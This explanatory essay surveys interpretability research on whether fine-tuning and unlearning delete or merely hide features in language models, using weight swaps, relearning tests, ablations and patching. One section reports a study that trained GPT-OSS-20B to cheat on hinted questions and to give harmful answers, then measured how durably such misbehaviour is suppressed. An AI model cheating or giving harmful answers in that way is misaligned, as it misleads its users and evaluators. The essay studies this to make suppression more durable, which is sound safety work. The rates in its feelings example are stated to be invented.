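Redundancy is a problem for weight swaps too. Sun and colleagues found that disabling a modest set of early neurons could make the behaviour collapse suddenly, though no single neuron accounted for it. Testing every neuron exactly also takes about 25 hours for the smallest model and 20 days for the largest. A gradient-based approximation takes seconds, but only 80% of its top 1,000 neurons matched those from the exact test in the smallest model, and only 49% in the largest.

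To look for lost features, a researcher would copy weights in the other direction, from the base model into the chat model. In the toy example, this separates three fates that are hard to tell apart from activations alone:

| Base weights copied into the chat model | Bypassed | Removed | Unread |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layers before the neuron | old behaviour returns | no effect | no effect |
| The neuron itself | no effect | old behaviour returns | no effect |
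| The later layer that reads it | no effect | no effect | old behaviour returns |

The table assumes that fine-tuning made only one of these changes. If it both removed a feature and changed the layer that reads it, neither swap works alone, and the researcher has to restore the neuron that writes the feature and the layer that reads it together. If fine-tuning added a new behaviour, restoring the base weights of the neurons behind it should make the behaviour disappear, whether those neurons were repurposed or write a new feature. To tell these two cases apart, the researcher also has to check whether the base model already used the direction those neurons write.

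## How can a deleted feature be told from a hidden one?

When a model stops showing a behaviour, fine-tuning may have removed the feature behind it, or the feature may survive without affecting the output. Swapping weights can separate these cases, but only if a researcher knows roughly which weights to swap. Other tests need less prior knowledge. A researcher can check whether a readout still recovers the feature from the model's activations, measure how much the feature still contributes to them, or retrain the model and see whether it regains the behaviour faster than a model that never had it would learn it. Language models trained to forget facts from pretraining have usually kept most of them. But these tests can disagree, and retraining speed is especially easy to misread.

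### Why a feature can be hard to cut out

Samanta, Singh and Chaudhuri (2026), in *Hidden, Not Deleted*, studied a network small enough to trace every feature exactly. It is an autoencoder, which compresses its input and then tries to rebuild it. The input $x$ has 16 numbers, one per feature. Each is zero 90% of the time and otherwise lies between 0.2 and 1. The network compresses them into a vector $h$ with only four entries:

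$$h = Ex \qquad \hat x = \text{ReLU}(Uh + b)$$

Each column of $E$ is the direction that one feature writes to $h$. The matching row of $U$ and entry of $b$ read that feature back out. Sixteen directions can't all be at right angles in four dimensions, so some features have to overlap. In the main experiments, the researchers made features A and B point in exactly opposite directions. When 1,200 networks learned their own directions, A and B still ended up nearly opposite in 5% to 48% of them, depending on how strongly the data kept the two features from occurring together.

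The obvious way to delete B is to remove its direction from $h$. If the directions of A and B have a cosine similarity of $\rho$, this leaves A with $1-\rho^2$ of its squared length. If they are exactly opposite ($\rho = -1$), it removes A entirely. In 30 networks, removing B's direction made B undetectable but also raised the error in rebuilding A from 0.020 to 0.046.

If the directions of A and B are not exactly aligned, a skewed projection can delete B and leave A intact. But it has to stretch some other vector by a factor of at least $1/\sqrt{1-\rho^2}$, where $\rho$ is the similarity between the two directions. The factor is 2.3 for a similarity of 0.9 and 7.1 for 0.99, so removing B this way disturbs everything else more when the two features are closer. Silencing B's output avoids this distortion.

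### Recovering a feature from a silent output

Samanta and colleagues next trained the networks to keep B's output near zero, with $E$ fixed. They measured detection as the chance that an input containing B produces a higher B output than one without it, so guessing would score 0.5. Detection fell from about 0.85 to 0.505. Resetting a single number, B's entry in $b$, to its value before this training raised it to 0.815. B's signal was still present after the training, but too low to pass through the ReLU. Its contribution to $h$ had to survive because $E$ was fixed, so the informative result is that resetting one number restored most of the lost detection. At a threshold with about 1% false alarms, the repaired networks still detected only 35.5% of the inputs that contained B.

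Another attempted repair raised the output for B but made detection of B worse. The researchers replaced ReLU with the absolute value, which turns a hidden negative signal into a visible positive one. Suppose the signal before ReLU is $x_B - x_A - 1.5$. It is $-1$ with B alone at 0.5 and $-2$ with A alone at 0.5. The absolute values are 1 and 2, so the output for B is larger when only A is present. Detection fell to 0.159, far worse than guessing. Anyone who tested only inputs containing B would have wrongly concluded that B was back. An experiment that restores a lost behaviour in a chat model therefore also needs prompts on which the base model did not show that behaviour.

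A repair can also fail when the feature survives. In networks with an extra trainable layer before the output, resetting the same number raised detection only to 0.538, compared with 0.787 before suppression. Restoring B's output weights as well raised it to 0.688. In networks that used GELU, suppression made B's output about 20 times smaller, so it looked inactive, but it still carried nearly all the information, and detection stayed at 0.851.

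### How training on other outputs weakens a feature

Real fine-tuning rarely keeps the early weights fixed. When the researchers trained $E$ at the same rate as the other weights, the length of B's direction fell from 0.2 to 0.0023, and resetting B's entry in $b$ no longer helped. To test whether the penalty on B's output caused this, they took 30 networks in which they had already suppressed B's output with $E$ fixed, and trained three copies of each for another 5,000 steps with $E$ free to change. They also trained a linear probe to detect B from $h$.

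| Further training | Length of B's direction | Detection by a linear probe |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.2000 | 0.867 |
| The other 15 outputs, with B in the inputs | 0.0025 | 0.508 |
| The other 15 outputs, with B always zero | 0.2000 | 0.702 |
| B's output only | 0.1756 | 0.882 |

Training on the other outputs nearly eliminated B's contribution, even though the loss did not include B's output. Training on B's output alone barely weakened that contribution.

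In this experiment B is unrelated to the other features, so it only adds noise to their readouts. Suppose B contributes with strength $v$, and the readout for A picks up a fraction $c$ of it. If B has variance $\sigma^2$, the average squared error on A rises by $c^2 v^2 \sigma^2$. The gradient of this increase with respect to $v$ is $2c^2\sigma^2 v$, so training steadily shrinks $v$. If B never occurs, $\sigma^2$ is zero and $v$ doesn't change, as in the third row.

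For chat training, this would mean that a feature is most at risk if conversations still activate it but it no longer helps the model predict their text. However, features of real text are rarely unrelated, and a feature that helps predict others may survive for that reason. Samanta and colleagues do not claim that language models behave like their network.

Even at about 1% of its original length, B was not entirely gone. A more flexible probe, built from decision trees, still detected it with a score of 0.718, compared with 0.931 before suppression. Adding noise a tenth as large as the typical activation lowered the score after suppression to 0.506, but the same noise had hardly affected detection before suppression. The linear probe can also wrongly suggest that a feature has weakened. In the third row, its score dropped to 0.702 although B's direction had not changed, presumably because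 the other features had moved and interfered with it more.

### Wrappers around old abilities

Jain, Kirk and colleagues (2023) made an influential early argument that fine-tuning mostly hides abilities, in *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks*. They pretrained small transformers to count how often particular letters occur in artificial strings, then fine-tuned them to count the letter b, using strings that always contained one more b than a. A model can solve this task by counting a's, as it already could, and adding one. They call such a small late addition a "wrapper".

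After this fine-tuning, the models did badly when asked to count a's. Deleting 5 to 15 neurons restored the ability if the learning rate had been low. This is strong evidence that the ability had only been hidden, because deleting neurons can't teach a model to count. Linear probes could usually still recover the number of a's from the middle layers, though less well after fine-tuning at a higher learning rate.

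Retraining on the old task also worked quickly. Models that had seen many b-counting examples in pretraining could count a's again after 100 to 1,000 steps. Models that had seen few needed about 3,000, modestly fewer than the 4,500 needed by a comparison model that had learned to count only b's.

Jain and colleagues repeated the test with six models that write children's stories. They trained the models to stop including plot twists, then retrained them to include twists again. After 30 steps of retraining, the models included twists in 44% to 88% of their stories, compared with 31% for a control model that had never seen twists in pretraining. But four of the six had still included twists in 31% to 69% of their stories before any retraining. The fairest comparison is with the other two, which started at 12%, the same as the control. They had a smaller early advantage, reaching 44% and 56%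 after 30 steps. After 3,000 steps they were at 81% and 75%, and the control was at 81%.

### What unlearning leaves behind

Unlearning experiments are a hard test of whether features survive, because the training is meant to delete something. Hong, Zou and colleagues (2024), in *Dissecting Fine-Tuning Unlearning in Large Language Models*, trained Llama 2 7B Chat and OLMo 7B to forget ten well-known subjects each, such as Harry Potter. They used DPO and a method called Gradient Difference, which makes the model worse at predicting text about the subject while keeping its other outputs close to the original. They then restored parts of the original model, up to five layers at a time, and measured how far the logits returned to their original values:

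$$KRS = 1 - \frac{\text{squared error after restoring}}{\text{squared error before restoring}}$$

| Restored from the original model | Knowledge recovery score (KRS) |
|---|---|
| MLP value vectors | below 0.001 |
| Attention outputs, with the MLPs held fixed | at most about 0.08 (Llama) and 0.2 (OLMo) |
| MLP activations in the last two or three layers | 0.8 or higher |
| MLP activations and attention outputs together | above 0.9 at best |

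Hong and colleagues conclude that unlearning left the knowledge in the value vectors and changed how the model retrieves it. The first row is weak evidence for this, because restoring a neuron's value vector has no effect if the neuron no longer fires, whether or not unlearning had damaged that vector. The third row is better evidence, because the unlearned model's own value vectors nearly reproduced the original output once their neurons fired as before.

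However, the experiment doesn't show that the knowledge survived. As with other activation swaps near the output, the restored activations may have carried an answer that the original model computed in earlier layers, even if the unlearned model no longer contained the fact. The experiment also doesn't show whether the neurons stopped firing because their keys changed or because the residual stream reaching them did.

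In *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, Deeb and Roger (2024) tested for hidden knowledge without using anything from the original model. They made Llama 3 8B forget a set of facts, such as the years of major events in the 20th century, then retrained it on four fifths of these facts and tested it on the rest. Learning when one event happened doesn't reveal when an unrelated one did, so any recovery on the remaining facts has to come from knowledge still in the weights.

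For facts from pretraining, the unlearned models recovered at least 88% of the accuracy that the original model reached after the same retraining, whichever of the three unlearning methods was used. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) found that retraining on text with similar sentence structure to the forgotten material restored almost all of it after about 24 steps.

The result was different for made-up birthdays that Deeb and Roger had taught the model by fine-tuning. With two of the three methods, retraining recovered less than 35% of the original accuracy. A model that had never seen the birthdays reached up to 31.2% accuracy on these multiple-choice questions, so there was little left to recover. The test can detect hidden birthdays, because when Deeb and Roger stored birthdays in the first half of the layers and trained only the second half to hide them, retraining raised accuracy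 from 35% to 83%.

Facts learned by fine-tuning may therefore be easier to delete than facts learned in pretraining, and the base-model features that chat training could remove all come from pretraining. However, Deeb and Roger note that their test may miss facts hidden separately in different parts of the network, because retraining on some of them might not recover the others.

### Choosing a model to compare with

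Most relearning tests retrain a model on the forgotten material itself, which teaches it again, so the result depends on which model it is compared with. Suppose a model never trained on a subject needs 100 steps to learn a fact, a model trained on everything about the subject except that fact needs 30, and a model trained on the whole subject that seems to have lost the fact needs 25. The third model needs 75 fewer steps than the first, but 70 of those come from training on the rest of the subject, and only 5 can come from earlier training on the fact.

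In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) pretrained a 100-million-parameter model on equal amounts of English and Korean, and another on English alone. They then trained the bilingual model to match the English-only model's outputs in both languages until the two behaved almost identically. When they next trained both on Korean, the formerly bilingual model learned it much faster.

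A model with random starting weights, trained to imitate the same outputs, later learned Korean about as slowly as the English-only model did. The bilingual model's faster learning must therefore have come from its old weights, not from the imitation training. It could have come from Korean grammar, vocabulary, or something more general, since the bilingual model had also seen twice as much text.

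In *Binding-Specific Relearning Savings for Test-Time Continual Learning*, Zhou (2026) taught Qwen2.5-1.5B invented facts such as "Myrorak's element is zoridium", using different versions of the training to isolate a single fact. In one version, the model saw the fact. In a control version, it saw "Myrorak" and "zoridium" equally often, but never together. In another, it learned a wrong element for Myrorak. After each version, Zhou trained the model on other new facts until it had partly forgotten the old ones, and then on the correct fact.

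The model that had once learned the fact relearned it about 0.7 of a training step sooner than the control, a saving of about 18% on the nearly 4 steps a completely new fact took. Models first taught a wrong answer had no such advantage, so practice at answering questions about Myrorak's element doesn't seem to explain the saving. The forgetting was only partial, and before retraining the model that had learned the fact still favoured the right answer slightly more than the control did, but its advantage remained after a statistical adjustment for that head start.

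Researchers can also combine relearning with weight swaps to find which layers hold a trace of earlier training. *Lost but not erased* (2026) trained a speech model on German and then on another language. The model later relearned German faster than models with no earlier German training learned it. When the researchers swapped layers between this model and one without any German training, the advantage shrank most for swaps of the earliest layers, which process sound before the model identifies speech sounds.

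Even comparisons with a well-chosen model may give different results on different datasets. *UNO* (2025) compared image generators that had unlearned a category with generators retrained from scratch without it. After the same relearning attack, the unlearned generators produced less of the forgotten category than the retrained ones on handwritten digits, but more of it on faces.

### When suppression slows relearning

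On the handwritten digits, some models relearn a suppressed ability more slowly than a model that never had the ability learns it for the first time. This suggests that relearning speed depends on more than how much of the ability survived.

In *Suppressing Misaligned Behaviors in Language Models, Durably*, He, Jiang and colleagues (2026) trained the open model GPT-OSS-20B to cheat on multiple-choice questions by following hints that point to a wrong answer. They then suppressed the cheating in several ways and retrained the model on 2,000 of the original cheating examples. They did the same with a version that gave harmful answers after training on insecure code, retraining it on up to 18,000 examples. Their own method, PEARL, is a form of reinforcement learning that starts some attempts partway through a bad answer so the model learns to recover.

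| Suppression method | Cheating, before → after retraining | Harmful answers, before → after retraining |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 5.9% → 35.5% | 3.8% → 14.8% |
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 6.6% → 36.3% | 3.2% → 6.3% |
| PEARL | 2.0% → 21.8% | 1.0% → under 2% |

The first two methods left nearly the same amount of harmful behaviour, but the behaviour returned more than twice as strongly after supervised fine-tuning. A low rate right after suppression is therefore a poor guide to how easily a behaviour will come back. No method was best in every case, and on the smaller Qwen3-4B, supervised fine-tuning resisted 2,000 cheating examples better than PEARL did.

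These figures measure how durable the suppression is, not whether the behaviour was deleted. When GPT-OSS-20B first learned to cheat, 2,000 examples raised its cheating rate from 26.1% to 70.3%. After suppression, 2,000 examples brought it to only about 36%, or 22% with PEARL. If both rounds of training used similar settings, all three methods made the model slower to learn cheating than it was before it had ever cheated. Deletion alone wouldn't do that, so suppression must have added some resistance, which could be masking any traces of the old behaviour that remain.

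In the clearest example, *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) pretrained models from scratch and tried to keep them from learning medicine. They filtered the most medical documents out of the training text. For some models, they also used one training step in every 50 to make the model worse at predicting medical documents. For others, they applied RMU, the unlearning method mentioned earlier, after pretraining. They then counted how many tokens of medical research text each model had to train on before it predicted such text as well as a model trained without any filtering. The multiples in brackets are relative to filtering alone.

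| Model size (parameters) | Filtering alone | Filtering, then RMU | Filtering, with suppression during pretraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| 113 million | 0.13 million | 0.17 million (1.3×) | 0.39 million (3.1×) |
| 224 million | 0.12 million | 0.17 million (1.4×) | 0.47 million (4.1×) |
| 521 million | 0.12 million | 0.16 million (1.4×) | 1.58 million (13.5×) |
| 1.03 billion | 0.10 million | 0.15 million (1.5×) | 2.09 million (20.4×) |

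The largest suppressed model took 20 times as long to learn medicine as the model with filtering alone, even though that model had learned little medicine before retraining. A worse starting point doesn't explain this, because the largest model with RMU did even worse on medical questions before retraining than the suppressed one but caught up about 14 times faster. The difference also grew with model size, although the largest model used a weaker suppression setting. But Glarou and Jaggi pretrained only one model per setting, and 2.09 million tokens is just 0.01% of the tokens used to pretrain the largest model.

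If suppression can make a model relearn material 20 times more slowly than a comparison model that never learned it, suppression could also cancel the head start that surviving knowledge gives. A model that relearns as slowly as the comparison model may therefore still contain the feature. Fast relearning is better evidence that a feature survived than slow relearning is that it was deleted, provided the comparison model has the same related knowledge.

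Glarou and Jaggi leave open whether their suppressed models contain less medical knowledge or organize it differently. One could investigate this by retraining the models on some medical facts and testing them on unrelated ones, as Deeb and Roger did, although resistance to training could slow recovery in that test too.

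## How can rival explanations of one behaviour be tested against each other?

Suppose a chat model says it has no feelings, while its base model answers the same questions as if it were a person with feelings. Fine-tuning may have bypassed a base-model feature for first-person experience, repurposed a feature for disclaimers, or created a new feature. Researchers could compare these explanations by restoring the experience feature and ablating the disclaimer feature, separately and together. They would also need controls, because a model can compensate for an ablation, and restoring a feature can change the answer through a pathway the model doesn't normally use.

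### What each explanation predicts

The test measures how often the model claims a feeling when asked a fixed set of questions, such as "When were you last afraid?" Scorers should count evasive or garbled replies separately from denials. Otherwise, an intervention that merely damages the model could seem to stop it denying feelings.

Researchers should choose both old features by what they do in the base model on other text. The experience feature might fire where diary writers describe their emotions, and the disclaimer feature on phrases such as "this is not legal advice". If researchers instead picked features for their activity in the chat model on the questions being tested, those features would fit the denials even if a new feature caused them, as may have happened with refusal in Gemma 2 2B. A candidate for the new feature is the kind of chat-only latent that Minder and colleagues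 found to fire on personal questions, especially those about the model itself.

| Test on the chat model | Experience feature bypassed | Disclaimer feature repurposed | New chat feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Readout of both old features before the answer begins | experience weaker than in the base model | disclaimer stronger than in the base model | both about the same as in the base model |
| Set the experience feature to its base-model activation | claims of feelings return | little change | little change |
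| Ablate the disclaimer | little change | claims return | little change |
| Base-model weights that bring the claims back | earlier layers that feed the experience neurons | whatever newly triggers the disclaimer (earlier layers, or its neurons' keys) | the neurons that write the new direction |

Once the model has written "As an AI", the denial itself may make the experience feature inactive, so researchers who measure the feature after that point could mistake an effect of the denial for its cause.

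The weight swap is needed because a new feature might work through an old one. For example, fine-tuning might create a feature for questions about the model itself, which then activates the old disclaimer feature. The readout and the ablation would both point to the disclaimer feature. Only the weight swap would show that the change began in neurons that write to a direction the base model never used.

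### A two-by-two test

The two interventions give four versions of the chat model: unchanged, with the experience feature restored, with the disclaimer ablated, and with both changes. All the rates below are invented.

| Model | Answers that claim a feeling | Recovered fraction | Recovered fraction in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat model, unchanged | 0.05 | 0% | 0% |
| Experience feature restored | 0.12 | 9% | 22% |
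| Disclaimer ablated | 0.55 | 67% | 73% |
| Both | 0.74 | 92% | 92% |
| Base model | 0.80 | 100% | 100% |

The gap between the models is 0.75, so restoring the experience feature recovers $(0.12 - 0.05)/0.75 = 9\%$ of it. If the two interventions worked independently, together they would recover $9 + 67 = 76\%$. They recover 92%, and the difference is the interaction:

$$I = R_{both} - R_{restored} - R_{ablated} = 92 - 9 - 67 = 16 \text{ points}$$

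These results would count heavily against the bypassed experience feature as the main explanation, and in favour of the disclaimer. The experience feature would still matter, however. Restoring it adds 0.07 to the rate while the disclaimer is active and 0.19 once the disclaimer is gone, so a researcher who tested it only by itself would underestimate its effect. There is also no single correct way to divide the gap between the two, because their shares depend on the order of the interventions. The experience feature accounts for 9% of the gap and the disclaimer for 83% if we restore the feature first, compared with 25% and 67% if we restore it second.

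The last column shows that restoring the experience feature has nearly the same effect with and without the disclaimer when measured in log-odds, $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$, where $p$ is the rate of claimed feelings. Restoring it adds 0.95 with the disclaimer active and 0.85 without it. The same increase in log-odds changes the rate more when the model is close to an even split than when it almost always denies having feelings, so it would be premature to conclude that the disclaimer blocks the feature.

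Zhang and Nanda found a related problem in GPT-2 small. They used sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the office, John gave a book to", which the model should complete with "Mary". One attention head lowers the score of the correct name. After they corrupted the prompt, the correct name had an average probability of 0.03, so restoring this head's activation could lower it by at most 0.03. They missed the head when they measured probabilities but found it when they measured logit differences. Similarly, if a chat model claims feelings in 5% of answers, an intervention that strengthens its denials would be hard to detect because the rate can fall by at most 5 percentage points.

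Sample size also limits the conclusions. With 200 independent answers per condition, the interaction of 0.12 in raw rates has a standard error of about 0.05, so it would be only just distinguishable from chance. We also can't tell from the four rates what triggers the disclaimer or what accounts for the last 8% of the gap.

Researchers should also run the test in the base model, lowering the experience feature and raising the disclaimer feature to their chat-model levels. Changing features in a model before fine-tuning can give different results from changing them afterwards, as it did for the persona features in GPT-4o.

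### Running the crosscoder test in reverse

If restoring the experience feature does little, the chat model's later layers may have stopped reading it. A mirror image of the hybrid test that Minder and colleagues ran on Gemma 2 2B would help to check this. Instead of adding chat-only latents to the base model's activations, it adds a set $B$ of base-only latents to the chat model's:

$$h_B = h^{chat} + \sum_{j \in B} f_j\,\big(d_j^{base} - d_j^{chat}\big)$$

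Subtracting $d_j^{chat}$ avoids double-counting the part of the feature that the chat model still has. The activation $f_j$ comes from running both models on the same text, so each latent returns at roughly its base-model strength.

Researchers would then run $h_B$ through the chat model's later layers and measure whether its next-token probabilities move toward the base model's. They would also run $h_B$ through the base model's later layers. If only the base model's layers respond, the chat model probably no longer uses the feature. If the chat model's layers respond as well, they can still use the feature, and fine-tuning must have removed or bypassed it earlier in the network. If neither set of layers responds, the feature may be unrelated to the behaviour, or the latent may describe the feature poorly.

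The result would depend on the choice of text. Features that fine-tuning suppressed might rarely fire on answers the chat model wrote, so the reverse test should include answers the base model wrote.

Choosing the latents is harder, because BatchTopK crosscoders may offer very few base-only latents, and many of those from L1 crosscoders may be artefacts. If a supposedly base-only latent represents a feature already active in the chat model, adding it would double that feature instead of restoring a lost one. Latent scaling should therefore come first, to identify these artefacts. As a control, adding an equal number of shared latents at matching strength would show how much the output changes when no lost feature is restored.

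### Components that compensate for an ablation

If ablating the disclaimer had raised claims of feelings only to 0.10, the result could have meant that the disclaimer was unimportant or that something else produced the denials in its absence.

McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, showed how large such compensation can be. They gave a 7-billion-parameter model from DeepMind's Chinchilla family 1,209 prompts about facts and replaced the output of one layer at a time with its output on other prompts. When they did this to an attention layer in the middle of the network, changes in later layers made up for about 70% of the drop in the answer's logit. Some later attention layers promoted the answer more, and late MLP layers, which normally lower the score of the most likely token, lowered it less. A weak ablation effect is therefore poor evidence that a component is unimportant.

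Rushing and Nanda (2024) later looked for the cause in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*. They ablated single attention heads on ordinary pretraining text and found that models from several families partly compensated for the loss, by an amount that varied greatly from token to token. Possibly 30% of the compensation came from normalization, the step that divides the residual stream by a number proportional to its length. Removing a head usually shortens the stream, so normalization scales up what remains. They thought the rest was unlikely to have a single explanation.

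Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that there is one. They studied four chat models with 7 to 9 billion parameters that judged whether statements were true. In each, one or two neurons carried more than half of the verdict. The researchers varied the signal $\lambda$ from these neurons between 1, its normal value, and −1, its value for the opposite verdict. They then measured how much each of 81 later directions contributed to the verdict:

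$$E(\lambda) = \text{own} + \gamma\lambda$$

Here "own" is what the direction contributes without the signal, and $\gamma$ is its response to the signal. For 68 of the 81 directions, $\gamma$ was reliably different from zero. It was negative for 52 of these, which makes them counterweights. If own is 0.5 and $\gamma$ is −1, the direction contributes −0.5 in the intact model and +0.5 when the signal is gone. The direction follows the same rule in both cases, although the change can look like compensation for the lost signal. Lines fitted at three values of $\lambda$ predicted the contributions at two values in between fairly well, with $R^2$ from 0.65 to 0.91. However, Ahmad and colleagues had selected directions whose output promotes or suppresses words for true and false, so counterweights may be less common elsewhere.

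The interpretation of a small effect from ablating the disclaimer depends on why the effect is small. If counterweights reduce it, they are part of how the chat model normally works, and the small effect is a fair estimate of what the model would do without the disclaimer. If a second denial feature takes over, either feature alone would have been enough to cause the denials.

Another two-by-two test can find such a replacement. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) returned to the name-completion task in GPT-2 small. Ablating the three attention heads that normally write the correct name reduced its lead over the other name by only 0.28, from 2.57. Ablating them together with eight known backup heads did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of the separate effects. To find backups that were not already known, Gong and colleagues ablated each remaining head twice, once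 in the intact model and once after removing the main three, and looked for heads whose ablation had a larger effect the second time. Repeating this procedure after ablating the disclaimer could reveal a second source of denials.

Models may also undo a restoration. Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, found that in five of seven open model families, each layer tends to reverse part of what the previous layer wrote. The outputs of adjacent layers had an average cosine similarity of about −0.2, and a layer corrected more when the output before it was stronger. Patrawala and colleagues suggest this helps explain why steering often needs extreme amplification. Before concluding that the experience feature doesn't matter, researchers should check that it is still in the residual stream a few layers after they restored it. If it has faded, they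 can hold it at its base-model level across several layers.

### Patches that work through a dormant pathway

A successful patch can also be misleading. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, showed this with a network that copies a number through three hidden neurons. Neuron 1 holds the number but has an output weight of 0. Neuron 2 is always 0 but has an output weight of 2. Neuron 3 holds the number and has an output weight of 1. An input of 1 gives activations of (1, 0, 1) and an output of $2 \times 0 + 1 = 1$.

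Patching in the activations for an input of 5, which are (5, 0, 5), only along the direction midway between neurons 1 and 2 gives (3, 2, 1). The output is then $2 \times 2 + 1 = 5$, exactly as it would be for an input of 5, even though neuron 3 still has its old value of 1. Neuron 1 has no effect on the output, but patching in the difference in its value along this direction has activated neuron 2, which no real input does.

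Makelov and colleagues found a similar case in GPT-2 small, on the same name-completion task. They used distributed alignment search, which trains a direction so that patching it changes the output as intended. In an MLP layer that seemed to contribute little to the task, patching the learned direction reduced the model's preference for the correct name by 46.7%, while patching the entire layer increased it by 8%. When they removed the part of the direction that the layer's output weights ignore, the effect fell to 13.5%. A direction learned in the residual stream passed a similar check, as its effect fell only from 140.7% to 127.5%.

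Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) objected in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* that this check can reject a genuine direction. When they applied it to neuron 3 in the small network, the patched output fell from 5 to 1.8. The 1.8 depends on using the remaining part of the direction at its reduced length. Rescaling that part to length 1 brings the output back to 5, but rescaling also gives 5 for the dormant direction, so the check can't distinguish the two in a network this small. It can be more informative in GPT-2, where the output weights respond to at most 768 of the layer's 3,072 dimensions.

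The dispute was partly about metrics. The learned MLP direction changed which name GPT-2 preferred in only 4.2% of cases. Wu and colleagues considered this a failure to find anything. Makelov and colleagues preferred to measure the logit difference, because several components may share a signal, and a component that supplies half of it matters even if it never changes the answer on its own.

*Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) generalized the problem to "hidden pathways", meaning any part of a network that is inactive on natural inputs but affects behaviour under an intervention. In *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, Liu and Chen (2026) planted such pathways in four language models with up to 7 billion parameters to test ways of detecting them. They could switch the planted pathways off, so they knew exactly which patches depended on them.

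On a pronoun task, two common measures of how far a patched activation lies from natural ones were worse than guessing at identifying patches that gave the right answer through a planted pathway. A much better check was to limit later neurons to their normal range for the same answer and see whether the patch still worked. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect detection, this check scored 0.82 to 1.00 when the pathway pushed individual neurons outside their range. When every neuron stayed within its range and only the combination was unnatural, scores in the three larger models fell to between 0.39 and 0.70.

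Liu and Chen also found that training a direction to change the output makes the problem worse. On the pronoun task, when the planted pathways visibly affected individual neurons, 81% to 100% of DAS's successful patches worked mainly through those pathways. In unmodified GPT-2 and Pythia models, at most 0.8% of successful patches depended on neurons outside their normal range. In unmodified Qwen2.5-7B, about 30% did on a grammar task when the researchers barred DAS from using the genuine direction. An experience feature chosen in advance from diary text should therefore be safer than a direction trained to make the chat model claim feelings.

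Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, offer a simpler reference point: the effect of patching the whole state at the same place. They proved that when a state is split into parts at right angles to each other, the effects of the parts add up to roughly the effect of the whole. If one direction has three times the effect of the whole state, the rest must push the output back by about twice the whole state's effect. They found this pattern when they trained DAS on movie reviews in Qwen2.5-0.5B. In most cases, training DAS to match the natural effect, instead of rewarding ever larger effects, removed most of the excess.

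As a reference for the feelings test, researchers can copy the base model's entire residual stream into the chat model at the same layer and tokens. Suppose this raises the rate of claimed feelings to 0.30, while restoring the experience feature alone raises it to 0.70. Other parts of the base model's stream must then counteract the feature's effect, and 0.70 overstates how much the base model's full state increases such claims.

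### How strong an intervention should be

Interventions can also break the mechanism they are meant to test. Zhang and Nanda compared two ways of corrupting the name-completion prompts. Some heads in GPT-2 small copy the correct name, and on intact prompts they gave it 58% of their attention. Swapping a name in the prompt preserved this pattern but reversed the names' roles. Adding random noise to the name made the heads split their attention almost evenly between the two names, at 26% and 21%. Restoring the heads that normally direct their attention then recovered the full logit difference after a swap, but only about half after noise. A natural value from a matched prompt is therefore a better replacement than noise.

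For the experience feature, the natural limits are its activations in the two models on the same question. Researchers can move it from one to the other in steps:

$$a = a_{chat} + k\,(a_{base} - a_{chat})$$

At $k = 0$ nothing changes, and at $k = 1$ the feature is at its base-model level. Suppose the activation is 1 in the chat model and 4 in the base model. A steering vector that adds 20 then corresponds to $k = 20/3 \approx 6.7$, or nearly seven times the amount fine-tuning removed. If the model claims to have feelings steadily more often as $k$ rises from 0 to 1, the loss of the feature helps explain its denials. If the claims appear only at $k = 5$, the feature can produce them, but its loss doesn't explain why the chat model stopped making them.

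Setting the disclaimer feature to zero may also push it below its level in the base model, which would exaggerate its role. Ahmad and colleagues point out that zero and mean ablation change a feature's activation by a different amount on each prompt, depending on its natural value. It is better to set the feature to the base model's activation on the same question.

A random direction of equal length is a lenient control, because it may barely overlap with anything the later layers use. Restoring other real features at the same strength is a stricter test. Gong and colleagues used a stricter control still, keeping the 16 of 5,000 random sets of three heads that best matched the real set in depth, damage to task performance and overall change in output. Removing the real set let them identify the backup heads with a score of 0.94, where 0.5 is chance, while removing the matched sets gave about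 0.40. An equivalent control for the disclaimer would be other features whose ablation changes the chat model's output as much.

### Prompt formats and earlier chat data

The two models may also answer differently because they received different prompts. Researchers usually give a chat model its template, while a base model may get a plain interview. An interview suggests a human speaker, so the base model may claim feelings because people in interviews do. Suppose the chat model claims feelings in 5% of answers with its template and in 40% with the plain interview. Then the format accounts for 35 of the original gap's 75 percentage points, or 47%.

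Giving both models the same plain text removes the difference in format, but it may also remove the behaviour, since much of what distinguishes chat models depends on template tokens. It's best to test both models with and without the chat template and report the gap between them in each case. The wording should also identify the speaker in the same way for both models, because even a base model may deny having feelings when it continues a conversation labelled as one with an AI system.

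That could happen because developers sometimes add instructions and answers near the end of pretraining, so some "base" models have already seen chat data. This may be why some of them refuse harmful requests. Such a model might also already have a feature for an AI denying that it has feelings. Fine-tuning would then only have to strengthen that feature, and researchers would learn little from the experiment about how such a feature first arose.

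If developers have released the pretraining data, researchers can check for this by searching it for such denials. They can also repeat the readout on earlier checkpoints, which is possible with Olmo 3. If the disclaimer feature activates on legal text at every checkpoint, but activates on questions about an AI's feelings only after the developers added chat data, then training on that data repurposed the feature before the stage that the comparison counts as fine-tuning.
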